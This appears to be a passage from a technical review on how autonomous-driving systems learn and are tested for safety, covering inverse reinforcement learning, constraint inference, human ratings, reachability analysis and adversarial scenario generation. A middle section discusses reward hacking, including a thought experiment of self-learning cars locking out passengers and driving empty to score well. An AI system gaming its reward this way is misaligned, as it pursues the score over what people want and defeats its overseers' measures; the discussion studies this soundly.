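Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, here 0.3. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) use projection during training. After each step that trains the network to imitate the expert, they take several steps that move its unsafe outputs towards their projections. The trained network then drives without a filter to check its commands on the road.

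In a simulated racing task, the method cut the share of episodes with a violation from 15 per cent to 1 per cent, and the car was as fast as one trained by imitation alone. The best penalty weight left about six times as many violations as the method did. Cao and Borrelli prove that their method approaches the safe set under certain conditions, but the racing task doesn't meet them, so the evidence for the improvement is experimental. They attribute the improvement to the data that the safer policy collected during training.

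The method also needs a definition of which actions are safe in each state. On a race track, that depends mainly on the car and the edges of the track, but in traffic it depends on what other road users might do. A developer would therefore need something like the RSS formulas, with their disputed braking values, to define the safe actions before the method could project onto them.

### Removing the collision penalty

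Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, tested what happens when the reward contains no explicit penalty for any collision. They object to ordinary rewards because a car has to crash to learn that crashing is bad, and because distance alone can't distinguish a pedestrian waiting on the pavement from one about to step off it.

Part of the reward comes from models that relate images to language. One model continually compares an overhead view of the scene with descriptions of desirable and undesirable driving. When a detector finds a possible hazard, a larger model examines several camera frames and describes the risk. Both models run only during training, since the larger one would be too slow to control a car.

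Without the collision penalty, the policy still had few collisions in the CARLA simulator. It hit pedestrians and other vulnerable road users less often than any other method in the comparison. With the normal reward, its average collision severity was 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the strongest competing method that used the same kind of models.

The result supports replacing a late, rare signal with an earlier one. It doesn't show that a car can learn to avoid pedestrians without a reward for it, because the language models marked dangerous scenes as bad before any contact. The researchers also call the setting "no-reward-after-collision", which suggests that the car still lost any reward it would have earned after a crash. A designer who uses the earlier signal relies on the language models' judgement of danger, and the researchers warn that such models sometimes describe things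 that aren't there.

### How policies exploit a score

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides specification gaming, also called reward hacking, into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the learner finds a gap in the simulated world. The first kind requires a new reward and the second a better simulator, although the boundary between them isn't sharp.

Driving research has some mild examples of flawed rewards. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that was rewarded for every second it kept moving. The car learned to avoid collisions, but it drove too conservatively because nothing rewarded speed. Without a reward for using the right-hand lane, it also kept switching between two safe lanes. In the racing game that Knox and colleagues reviewed, a reward for staying near the centre of the track kept the car from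 taking the fastest line.

More blatant cases come from other tasks, where learners have gone in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. Knox and colleagues found nothing that obvious in published driving research. They suspect that designers who tune rewards by trial and error remove such loopholes before publishing, which would leave the subtle ones.

NAVSIM's first version has loopholes of both kinds. It doesn't blame the ego vehicle for certain collisions from behind, so a plan that brakes hard for no reason can get the same score whether the road behind is empty or a lorry is ten metres back. The traffic also doesn't react to the plan, so a driver who gave way to the human will give way to any plan, including one that forces its way in. The second version adds reactive traffic to address this gap in the simulation.

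### A design fault or an alignment problem?

Researchers disagree about whether these errors are part of AI alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what people actually want. Knox and colleagues consider the term "reward hacking" unfair because the learner has correctly maximised a flawed function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue, not only an alignment issue" and recommends recording the real measures of success separately from the reward. On this view, an engineer who finds a loophole should fix the reward and test again.

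The opposing argument is that a strong enough learner will always find another loophole. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) illustrates this with a thought experiment. A company releases a fleet of reasonably safe cars that continue to learn on the road. The reward penalises accidents, driving below the speed limit and jerky movement. One day, all the cars stop. When the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive empty along the motorway at exactly the speed limit. They have no accidents and score almost perfectly because nobody thought to reward carrying passengers.

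Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues nevertheless think that most machine learning is free of this problem. They call misalignment "strategic" only when a learner changes the world during training to earn more reward, as the empty cars do. They prove that a network trained on a fixed set of data can't do this. They also prove that people can check a simulator-trained policy in a reasonable time before release, if they can recognise a bad outcome when they see one. The UN rules already exclude the case that worries them most by banning learning in real time.

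The assumption about human checkers is reasonable for locked doors and empty cars, but much weaker for the fault Knox and colleagues found in published rewards, a crash penalty that was far too small. A person who watched each policy drive for a week could not tell one that crashes every 100,000 kilometres from one that crashes every 400,000.

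## Inferring what counts as safe from recordings and human judgements

Designers who choose a crash penalty by hand often make it far too small, so some researchers try to infer the right reward from how good drivers behave. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would make the recorded driving the best choice. A reward can guide a policy in situations that nobody recorded, whereas imitation without a reward only copies what drivers did. For example, if drivers stay 44 metres back because they need that distance to stop, a policy with the right reward will drop further back in the rain.

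### Many rewards, one way of driving

Suppose recordings show that careful drivers hang back behind a lorry rather than close up. A reward of 1 for hanging back and 0 for closing up explains this, but so does a reward of 0 for hanging back and −1,000 for closing up. Even a reward of 0 for both fits. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a constant reward like this makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any driver.

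The maximum-entropy form of the method gets more out of the data. It assumes that drivers usually take the better action but sometimes take a worse one, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If $Q(a)$ is the total reward a driver can expect after action $a$, the probability of choosing $a$ is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(a')/\lambda}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how random the choices are. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and drivers hang back 90 per cent of the time. Hanging back must then be worth $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 points, more than closing up.

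But 2.2 is a total, and the recordings don't show what it consists of. Suppose closing up saves a little time and carries a one in a thousand chance of a crash. All of these rewards give a difference of 2.2:

| Value of the time saved | Dislike of being close | Cost of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 0 | 12,200 |

The three rewards lead to identical driving behind the lorry but very different driving elsewhere. If pulling out at a junction carries a 1 per cent chance of a crash, the first reward gives a policy no reason to avoid it. The expected loss is 22 points under the second reward and 122 under the third.

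More recordings of the same kind would not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that an analyst who knows exactly how often the driver takes each action in each state can still choose any function $v$ and find a reward that fits:

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $\pi(a|s)$ is how often the driver takes that action, $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that it leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The function $v$ is the value of each state, meaning the total reward a driver can expect from there on. It is free because the observed percentages leave one number per state undetermined. With two actions, for example, each state has two unknown rewards but only one observed percentage.

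One of those numbers belongs to the state "has just crashed". An analyst can make it as low as they like, adjust the other rewards to compensate, and still match every recording. The theorem also assumes that the analyst has seen the driver in every state, but recordings of careful drivers contain no crashes, so they can't show how much worse a crash is than a delay.

The ambiguity does no harm if the policy only has to drive on the same roads under the same conditions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that a learned reward is good enough for finding the best policy if it has the same best policies as the true reward. But a developer who only wanted to reproduce familiar driving could use behaviour cloning. Inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to help at the junction, where the three rewards differ.

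Cao and colleagues also proved that recordings of the same drivers in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. Suppose rain raises the crash risk of closing up from one in a thousand to two, and drivers now hang back 99 per cent of the time, which makes the difference 4.6 points. If drivers have no separate dislike of being close, the two equations give a crash penalty of about 2,400 and a time saving worth 0.2. The calculation assumes that both the analyst and the drivers know the crash risk in each condition. If drivers believe that rain makes a crash ten times as likely, the same recordings give a crash penalty of about 270.

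### Caution as a sign of high stakes

*Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) proposes another source of information, the extra care that people take when a mistake would be catastrophic. People walk much more carefully on a cliff path than when carrying a full glass across a room. A learning method that can measure that care can treat a fall as far worse than a spill, even though people avoid both.

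The proposal is meant for robots that work closely with people, in settings too complex for anyone to write down a reward that covers every injury. On the road, however, care seems hard to measure. A developer might use early braking or repeated glances as signs of care, but drivers also brake early when they see a police car, to avoid a speeding fine rather than a catastrophe. These signs would also miss dangers that drivers are used to. People pass oncoming lorries on country roads with two metres to spare and show no particular care, although a collision would probably kill them.

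### Gains that drivers never take

Constraint inference is used to look for limits that drivers respect whatever they could gain by breaking them, so it doesn't require deciding how bad a crash is. It assumes that the ordinary reward, such as progress, is already known. If an action would increase that reward but no driver takes it, that is evidence of a limit.

Suppose drivers can follow a lorry at 10, 20 or 30 metres, and shorter gaps save time, so the three choices earn 2, 1 and 0 points. Under the maximum-entropy formula with $\lambda=1$, drivers without any limit would choose 10 metres about 67 per cent of the time. The chance that ten drivers would all avoid it is about one in 56,000, so a rule against 10-metre gaps would explain ten such recordings much better than no rule. Now suppose that spray from the lorry makes the 10-metre gap unpleasant, so it earns −3 points. Drivers without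 any limit would then choose it only about 1 per cent of the time, and its absence from ten recordings would be almost no evidence of a rule.

The result therefore depends on the assumed reward. A designer who overestimates how much drivers want to save time will mistake their preferences for limits.

Most tests on real traffic use highD, a set of recordings from German motorways. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divided it into 3,041 scenarios, in which a simulated car has to reach its destination among the recorded vehicles. The paper mainly studied two limits, a speed of at most 40 m/s and a gap of at least 20 metres, and counted how often the trained policy broke them. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used the same task.

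*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets users set how confident they want to be that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the real one. At 70 per cent confidence, its policies broke the two motorway limits less often than competing methods' policies did, and earned more reward. The higher reward matters because a policy can easily reduce violations by making less progress.

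The limits are lenient. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes them as ensuring a safe speed and a proper distance, but a car travelling 20 metres behind another at 40 m/s (144 km/h) satisfies both. Its headway is half a second, the same as the follower's in the two-car scene. A low violation rate shows that a method can recover a simple limit, which is much easier than finding out what makes motorway driving safe.

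### Filling in a formula

Other methods produce a rule that people can read. The simplest way to learn an STL formula is to write one with a blank in it, such as "the gap is always at least $c$ metres", and have a program find the largest $c$ for which every recording satisfies the formula. If the smallest gaps in five recordings are 31, 28, 26, 24 and 9 metres, $c$ is 9. One tailgater or one faulty vehicle detection can therefore set the limit. If the developer lets one recording break the rule, $c$ rises to 24. Unsafe examples would help to place the limit, but recordings of careful drivers don't contain any.

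*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) also learns which measurements belong in the formula. A decision tree sorts examples by comparing measurements with a series of thresholds, and a "one-class" tree learns from acceptable driving alone. The comparisons translate directly into logic. One rule from the highD recordings requires, among other things, that the measurement p_rel_1 lie between 219.6 and 500 and that p_rel_3 exceed 344.91.

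A computer can check a trajectory against this rule, and an engineer can see what is being checked, which is usually not possible with a learned reward. But it would be difficult to explain to a court why the limit is 219.6. The rule also describes a single instant. Adding "always" in front makes it an STL formula, but a rule of this form can't express an order of events, such as staying stopped until a school bus has finished loading or unloading.

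### Choosing between two drives

People can judge driving that no recording contains, including simulated crashes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) mentions the hope that different kinds of data will each remove some of the ambiguity in a reward. The usual method shows a person two drives, $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$, and asks which is better. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), which asks annotators for the more ethically appropriate drive, uses the standard Bradley–Terry model:

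$$P(\tau_A\succ\tau_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\tau_A)-R(\tau_B))}}$$

$R$ is a learned reward summed over the whole drive, and training adjusts the reward until the predicted probabilities match people's choices. If three quarters of annotators prefer $\tau_A$, its $R$ should be about 1.1 higher than the other drive's.

Annotators can compare a crash with a delay directly, a comparison that recordings don't contain. But their answers don't establish how much worse the crash is. Almost nobody prefers the crash, so in the formula a difference of 10 points fits the answers nearly as well as one of 10,000. To measure the difference, researchers would have to ask whether people prefer a ten-minute delay or a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, and a pair of video clips can't show a chance that small.

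Preferences are more informative about everyday trade-offs. For *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 5,730 pairs of paths from NAVSIM scenes, each pairing the human driver's path with an alternative. In some pairs, one path left the lane and made more progress. In others, the paths differed only in progress, and the human's was always slower. One of the researchers labelled all 1,166 test pairs, leaving out cases that were too ambiguous, and preferred the human's path in 608 of 663 lane pairs (91.7 per cent) but only 304 of 503 progress pairs (60.4 per cent).

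For the training pairs, Song and colleagues assumed that the human's path was better in every lane pair and used the language model GPT-5 to label the progress pairs. GPT-5's labels matched the researcher's on 82 per cent of the progress pairs in the test set. Each "human preference" in the training set was therefore either an assumption or GPT-5's prediction of one person's opinion.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reused the test pairs but removed 304 of them as ambiguous, typically because both paths were safe and differed only slightly in progress. This was about a quarter of the set, and the annotator had already removed the unclear cases. The cut also seems to have been one-sided. A metric based on distance from the human's path always picks that path, and it was right on 608 of the remaining 862 pairs (70.53 per cent). If the labels didn't change, the human's path was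 preferred in all 304 removed pairs.

The annotator had favoured the slower human in the same number of progress pairs, 304. If these are the same pairs, the faster path wins every remaining comparison in which only progress differs. A model could then do well on that part of the test by always choosing the faster path.

### What people call reasonable

Sun and colleagues also collected direct judgements. They found 10,732 segments of human driving that scored badly on NAVSIM's extended rules and asked annotators whether each followed reasonable driving practices in context. They then split the segments into 33,577 two-second windows, of which only 15.3 per cent were labelled "failure". Annotators accepted a driver who crossed a double yellow line to get past a stopped truck, but not one who cut a corner through the opposite lane.

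On a test set of 1,083 windows, the rule-based score barely distinguished reasonable windows from unreasonable ones. It ranked a randomly chosen reasonable window above an unreasonable one about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. DriveJudge, which uses a vision-language model to select the rules that matter in a scene and ordinary code to calculate them, reached 79 per cent. The rules would probably do better on ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose scenes where the rules were likely to be wrong.

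*The Case for Negative Data* (2025) uses judgements of actions that the driver may never have taken. Its labellers see an image and a description of a scene and classify each of ten possible actions as safe, unsafe or reasonable.

### Driving instructors

Driving schools can provide both driving data and professional judgements of it. Yaak's *SafetyAI* describes a network trained on recordings from driving-school cars. Instructors drive difficult routes as demonstrators, then grade students on the same routes and log incidents. A second network learns to predict the grades, and the company uses it to tune the first. Yaak doesn't report the number of instructors or how consistently they grade. The approach is still attractive because students make mistakes that experts don't, and an instructor is there to mark them.

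For a similar reason, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) infers the reward from someone who is still improving. It notes that expert demonstrations alone can't show an intention to avoid danger.

Instructors' spoken corrections are another possible source. *Computational Teaching for Driving via Multi-Task Imitation Learning* (2024) recorded about seven hours of lessons that a professional instructor gave to 14 students on a Californian racetrack. The researchers transcribed the lessons and sorted the sentences by type of instruction, producing 4,500 trajectories with at least one instruction attached. Because a racing instructor teaches people to drive fast, these corrections would be a poor definition of safety on a public road.

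### Waymo's expert ratings

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Waymo, is the largest public effort to score paths for rare situations. It contains 4,021 twenty-second segments of events such as a flock of birds on the road or a falling scooter. Waymo has released expert ratings for the 479 segments in the validation set. For each segment, a model proposes up to 64 paths, and an automatic filter usually reduces them to fewer than 12. Raters pick three different kinds of path, including at least one good one, and score each from 0 to 10.

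Every path starts with 10 points. Raters take off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They may take off more when several faults coincide. Song and colleagues criticised the ratings for lacking a public rubric, a gap these rules partly fill. But read literally, the rules give 8 points to a path with a single safety fault, the same as to a path that brakes unnecessarily and is inefficient. That is above the 6 points that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. Raters presumably take off more than 2 points for a collision, but then the score depends on their discretion.

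To score a new path, the benchmark compares it with the three rated ones after three and five seconds. At normal speeds, a path within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise of a rated path at three seconds receives that path's full score. The tolerance is 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five seconds. Outside it, the score falls according to

$$s\times 0.1^{\,m-1}$$

where $s$ is the rated path's score and $m$ is the larger of the two deviations, each divided by its tolerance. A path that strays one and a half times the permitted distance from a perfect path would get 3.2, but the benchmark raises every result below 4 to 4. A sensible manoeuvre that no rater considered gets 4, and so does driving into the scooter.

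The ratings nevertheless measure something that distance from the recorded path doesn't. Among 19 submitted models, the two measures were only mildly correlated. Poutine, which used the rating score as its training reward, scored 7.99 on it, while AutoVLA, which used distance, scored 7.56. The two models also had different training data, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

### How far raters agree

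Xu and colleagues don't report how many people rated the paths or how often they agreed. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) reports agreement on a narrower task, in which three people rated interventions by an automatic emergency braking system. All three gave the same rating in over two thirds of cases. They saw only overhead replays with vehicles drawn as boxes, and the researchers expect camera footage to improve agreement.

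People may agree more easily about some parts of driving than others. In *DriveDNA* (2026), an auditor watched 240 one-minute windows of driving and checked the labels that software had assigned using thresholds. The auditor gave 12 unsure answers and agreed with the label in 93 per cent of the others. Agreement was perfect for slowing before a bend and lowest, at 84 per cent, for keeping a large headway, although RSS, the Highway Code and the motorway experiments all treat following distance as central to safety. The study compared one person with a formula, so it does not measure how much people agree with each other.

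### Feeling at risk and being at risk

Raters can agree about how safe a piece of driving is and still be wrong. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) separates psychological safety, which is how safe a person feels, from physical safety, which simulator studies usually measure by counting collisions. According to *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023), the link between actual and perceived collision risk "remains ambiguous".

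The largest study of the question, *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people. Participants watched short clips from 105 scripted motorway events, such as a car merging and then braking hard, and rated the most dangerous moment in each clip. The researchers used the ratings to estimate how perceived risk rose and fell during each event, then trained a neural network to predict that curve from the vehicles' movements. On events left out of training, the network's average error was 0.51 on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.62 and 2.12 for two established risk formulas refitted to the same data.

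Ratings therefore follow measurable motion, but not in the way the formulas assume. They also leave out duration, partly because the instructions asked only about the worst moment. A clip of steady close following and a clip of sudden braking had nearly the same peak risk, 5.4 and 5.1, but their average risks were 5.4 and 2.8. A developer who used such ratings as a reward would have the same problem as with STL robustness.

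People also confuse how likely an accident is with how bad it would be. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), participants watched real videos of small mishaps involving automated cars. Their risk ratings depended much more on how dangerous a possible accident seemed (standardised weight 0.77) than on how probable it seemed (0.30). The average rating was 4.0 when the video stopped 0.4 seconds before the mishap and 4.6 when it showed the mishap itself.

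That rise matters for Waymo's ratings because its raters can see what the other road users did next. A gap that would otherwise look acceptable may look reckless to someone who knows that the cyclist fell, but the driver had to choose without knowing the outcome. None of these studies compares ratings with crash rates, so they can't show whether highly rated driving leads to fewer crashes.

### Aurora's combination

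Aurora, a company that develops self-driving lorries, says it combines several of these methods. In *AI Alignment*, Bagnell (2024) describes a system that generates many manoeuvres, ranks them and follows the best one, many times a second. It learns the ranking mainly through maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on expert driving. Where expert recordings are missing or uninformative, staff label simulated tests, and some of these labels are preferences.

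A ranking learned this way gives a low reward to anything experts rarely do, whether it is deadly or just unusual. Aurora adds hand-written rules for situations such as wrong-way traffic and drivers who run red lights. For example, the vehicle must not leave the roadway or avoid one collision by causing another. Bagnell argues that expert drivers may never have faced such situations and could handle them badly, and that learning what engineers can simply design in is "slow, expensive, and error-prone". Aurora therefore uses learning for the common choices and leaves many of the rare, dangerous ones to engineers, who must anticipate them. The account is a company's description of its own practice, without test results.

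## Whether unsafe driving is the inverse of safe driving

Recordings of careful driving are plentiful, but recordings of dangerous driving are so scarce that Aurora's engineers write rules for many dangerous situations by hand. They could avoid much of that work if unsafe driving were simply the inverse of safe driving, because a good description of one would also describe the other. But "inverse" can mean at least four things:

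- the complement of a set, which is every state that isn't safe;
- the negation of a rule, which is every drive that breaks it;
- the reverse of a reward, which is whatever driving scores worst;
- low likelihood under safe data, which is whatever safe drivers seldom do.

Definitions based on unsafe states, traffic rules, rewards or recorded driving can classify the same drive differently. A car that crosses a solid line to get round a broken-down van may never enter an unsafe state, but it breaks a rule, earns a reward for making progress and does something that few recordings contain.

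### The complement of the safe states

With the brakes assumed earlier, a car heading for a wall at 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop. If it can't swerve, it will crash from any shorter distance and can avoid a crash from any longer one. At 10 m/s, the boundary is 6.25 metres. Every state is either safe or unsafe, so anyone who knows all the safe states also knows all the unsafe ones.

*An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) calls the set of unsafe states a backward reachable set. From any state in it, some disturbance can cause a failure within a given time, however well the controller responds. In the two-car version in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020), the disturbance is the other driver.

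The calculation runs backwards from the failures. A computer first marks every state in which the cars touch. It then steps back a fraction of a second and marks each state in which, whatever the ego vehicle does, the other car has a move that leads into the marked states. It repeats this until it has covered the chosen period. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, set this out as a game between two cars. In simplified form, their value for a state is Li and colleagues' safety value with the sign reversed and a second driver added:

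$$V(z)=\max_{\pi_A}\ \min_{\pi_B}\ \min_{0\le t\le T}\ \ell(z_t)$$

Here $z$ describes both cars, $\pi_A$ is the ego vehicle's policy, and $\pi_B$ is the other car's. The function $\ell$ is the distance between the cars, which is negative if they overlap. $V$ is the smallest distance between them over the next $T$ seconds when $\pi_A$ is chosen to maximize that distance and $\pi_B$ to minimize it. States with $V<0$ are unsafe and all others are safe.

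The division is exact once someone has decided what counts as a failure, how the vehicles move and what each driver might do. Leung and colleagues show that several published definitions of safety fit this framework and differ mainly in what they assume about the drivers. The two-car scene shows how much those assumptions matter. Suppose both cars can brake at any rate from 4 to 8 m/s², neither has a reaction delay and the leader can't reverse.

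| Definition | The state is unsafe if the cars collide when | Two-car scene |
|---|---|---|
| Constant motion | both keep their speed and steering | Safe |
| Contingency safety | the follower brakes to a stop and the leader keeps its speed | Safe |
| Worst-case game | the follower does its best and the leader its worst | Safe |
| RSS | the follower brakes at 4 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s² | Unsafe |
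| Safety Force Field | each car picks any of its own stopping manoeuvres | Unsafe |
| Forward reachable sets | each car does anything it physically can | Unsafe |

The worst-case game is less strict than it sounds. It counts the follower as safe because it assumes that the follower brakes at full force the instant the leader does. With a one-second delay, the follower would count as unsafe.

The assumptions also determine how much each driver must do to avoid a crash. For a car merging on to a motorway, Leung and colleagues restricted how hard the car already in the lane could steer and accelerate, because the merging driver has the duty to give way. The restriction changed which positions counted as unsafe, but Leung and colleagues don't say which definition is best.

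Even a perfect division of states into safe and unsafe doesn't separate good driving from bad, and neither do labels based on RSS distances. A driver looking at a phone 30 metres from the wall, at 20 m/s, is in a safe state for another quarter of a second. The complement of the safe set is more useful as a check while the car is moving. A filter allows the network any action well inside the safe set, but at the boundary it allows only actions that keep $V$ from falling.

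### The negation of a rule

Most formal traffic rules have the form $\mathbf{G}p$, or "always $p$". The negation is "at some moment, not $p$":

$$\neg\,\mathbf{G}p\iff\mathbf{F}\,\neg p$$

Suppose the rule requires a gap of at least 20 metres at all times, and a driver lets it fall to 15 metres for one second of a ten-minute drive. The drive breaks the rule, although the driver followed it for the other 599 seconds. A developer who labelled the whole drive unsafe and trained a network to avoid everything in it would mostly be teaching the network to avoid good driving.

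A car that causes a crash can also behave properly for most of its approach. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated collision with a pedestrian in which the car was clearly to blame, but by the RSS rules it behaved improperly only in the last quarter of its approach.

Rules with an "if" have even narrower negations. A driver breaks the school-bus rule only by reaching a bus whose signals are on and then moving before they go off. Doing the opposite of a careful driver in any other situation, such as stopping for a bus with its signals off, doesn't break the rule.

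Negation also produces a very mixed category. If safe driving means obeying ten yes-or-no rules, 1,023 of the 1,024 possible combinations of obeyed and broken rules are unsafe. "Unsafe" covers both a car that briefly exceeds the speed limit and one that runs a red light on the wrong side of the road. A network needs information about which rule the driver broke and when, which a program can get from the negated formula by checking each rule separately at each moment.

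Test engineers can use the negation to check a developer's claim that a policy always keeps the 20-metre rule. They can run a search program to look for a simulated drive that satisfies $\mathbf{F}\,\neg p$, and one such drive refutes the claim.

### A driver who wants to crash

With the signs of the earlier reward reversed, a car loses one point per kilometre and gains 400,000 for a crash. In the two-car scene, it would accelerate into the car ahead, hitting it in about three seconds at 2 m/s².

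Dangerous human drivers seldom want the opposite of what safe drivers want. Tired drivers want to arrive safely but react late, and hurried drivers put too much weight on saving time. To model them, a researcher would lengthen a reaction time or change a weight in the reward, without reversing the sign of any reward term.

A reversed reward is still useful for testing, where an opponent that wants a crash can find weaknesses quickly. Corso and colleagues simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. A search algorithm controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and its task was to find the most likely way for the car to fail. Its reward was

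$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{after a failure}\\ -10{,}000-1{,}000\,D & \text{if time runs out first}\\ -M & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

where $D$ is the final distance between the car and the pedestrian, and $M$ is larger for less likely movements and sensor errors.

This reward doesn't account for blame, and the easiest collisions to cause are ones the car can't prevent. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, all 25 failures involved a pedestrian coming too close to a car that had already stopped. An engineer can't improve a driving policy by studying these failures.

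The researchers therefore added RSS to the search. In a simpler test with one pedestrian, a collision counted only if the car had failed to respond properly for more than a set share of the drive. Without this condition, the most common result was a crash in which the car did nothing wrong. With it, the car behaved improperly at some point in every crash, and in most crashes for over a quarter of the time. They also rewarded the search for finding failures unlike its earlier ones. In the test with two cars, this produced four failures caused by a car approaching a pedestrian and six between the cars, but pedestrians still caused the other 15.

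Later studies had the same problem on a larger scale. *AdvFuzz* (2024) cites a study that generated 1,109 crash scenarios in 240 hours, all caused by the simulated traffic rather than the car under test. According to *KG-ASG* (2026), most methods that use hostile traffic still look for collisions or simple signs of risk, and often don't identify which vehicle was responsible.

### Crashes that a careful driver would have avoided

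Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how many generated crashes could be attributed to the car under test. They kept the hostile vehicle's path the same and replaced the tested car's braking with that of a careful and competent driver model from UN Regulation 157. If the model avoided the crash, they attributed the original crash to the tested car.

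| Scenario generator | Crashes the model driver would have avoided | Time the hostile vehicle exceeded physical limits |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS, the researchers' own | 88.7% | 0.04% |

By this standard, a tester who used STRIVE and counted every collision as a failure of the car would misclassify more than 90% of them.

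CARS selects the nearby vehicle that could most plausibly threaten the tested car as its opponent, updating this choice as the traffic moves. Its main reward formula has terms for approaching and hitting the tested car, but none for whether a careful driver could have escaped. Much of the improvement seems to come from more realistic movement. When Xiao and colleagues gave the opponent a simpler network that could represent only one broad plan of action at a time, the share of crashes that were avoidable fell to 45.2 per cent.

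The results also depend on the model driver. A Japanese model would have avoided 79.7 per cent of the crashes and one based on RSS 97.1 per cent, while 73.8 per cent were avoidable by all three models. At roundabouts, the figure for the main model fell to 57.5 per cent. The models can only brake along the tested car's original path, so they probably fail to avoid some crashes that a human could have avoided by steering.

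### What people do in real crashes

In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that the hostile drivers produced by earlier methods are too aggressive to be realistic. They went through about 1,000 surveillance videos of crashes and left out those that were unavoidable, unclear or lacking in context. This left about 144 crashes involving 385 road users, whose paths they reconstructed with image-recognition software. They then labelled each manoeuvre by whether it had made the situation better or worse.

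| Manoeuvre | Safe | Neutral | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 142 | 7 | 14 |
| Swerving | 86 | 5 | 20 |
| None | 0 | 40 | 83 |

Most of the unsafe labels went to people who did nothing, typically because they hadn't noticed or anticipated the danger. A driver with a reversed reward would be unlikely to crash that way.

Braking and swerving appear in both the safe and unsafe columns, so neither is dangerous in itself. In one video, a car cuts in front of a second car, which swerves into the path of a third, which swerves and brakes to avoid a collision. The second car's behaviour was labelled unsafe and the third car's was labelled safe. To distinguish them, a network needs information about where the other vehicles were and what would have happened without each manoeuvre.

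The researchers applied the same idea automatically to ordinary recordings. For each vehicle, they calculated

$$d=\text{risk of what it did}-\text{risk if it had carried on in its lane at the same speed}$$

A driver who lowered the risk by more than a threshold was labelled "safe", one who raised it by more than the threshold "unsafe", and the rest "neutral". The threshold was set to make the three groups roughly equal in size. About a third of the behaviour in recordings of normal traffic was therefore "unsafe" by design, which is reasonable for ranking drivers but not for estimating how many were dangerous.

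A network learned from these labels to place similar behaviour close together, and was then refined using the crash videos. To create a hostile driver, the system proposed 32 paths, kept the six that came closest to the car being trained, and chose the one most like known unsafe behaviour. Stoler and colleagues added this step to two existing generators, CAT and SEAL, and trained driving policies against the resulting hostile drivers.

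| Traffic used in training | Success | Crashed | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with real-crash step | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with real-crash step | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

Training against the original hostile drivers reduced crashes but sent more cars off the road, perhaps because the policies had learned to overreact. The real-crash step hardly changed the crash rate, but it raised success by three to four percentage points, mainly because fewer cars left the road. The paper reports this as an average relative gain of 9.2 per cent.

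A simple classifier using the network's arrangement picked the right one of the three labels 46.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. If unsafe behaviour were simply the opposite of safe behaviour, the classifier should have done much better, though errors in the automatic labels probably also lowered its accuracy.

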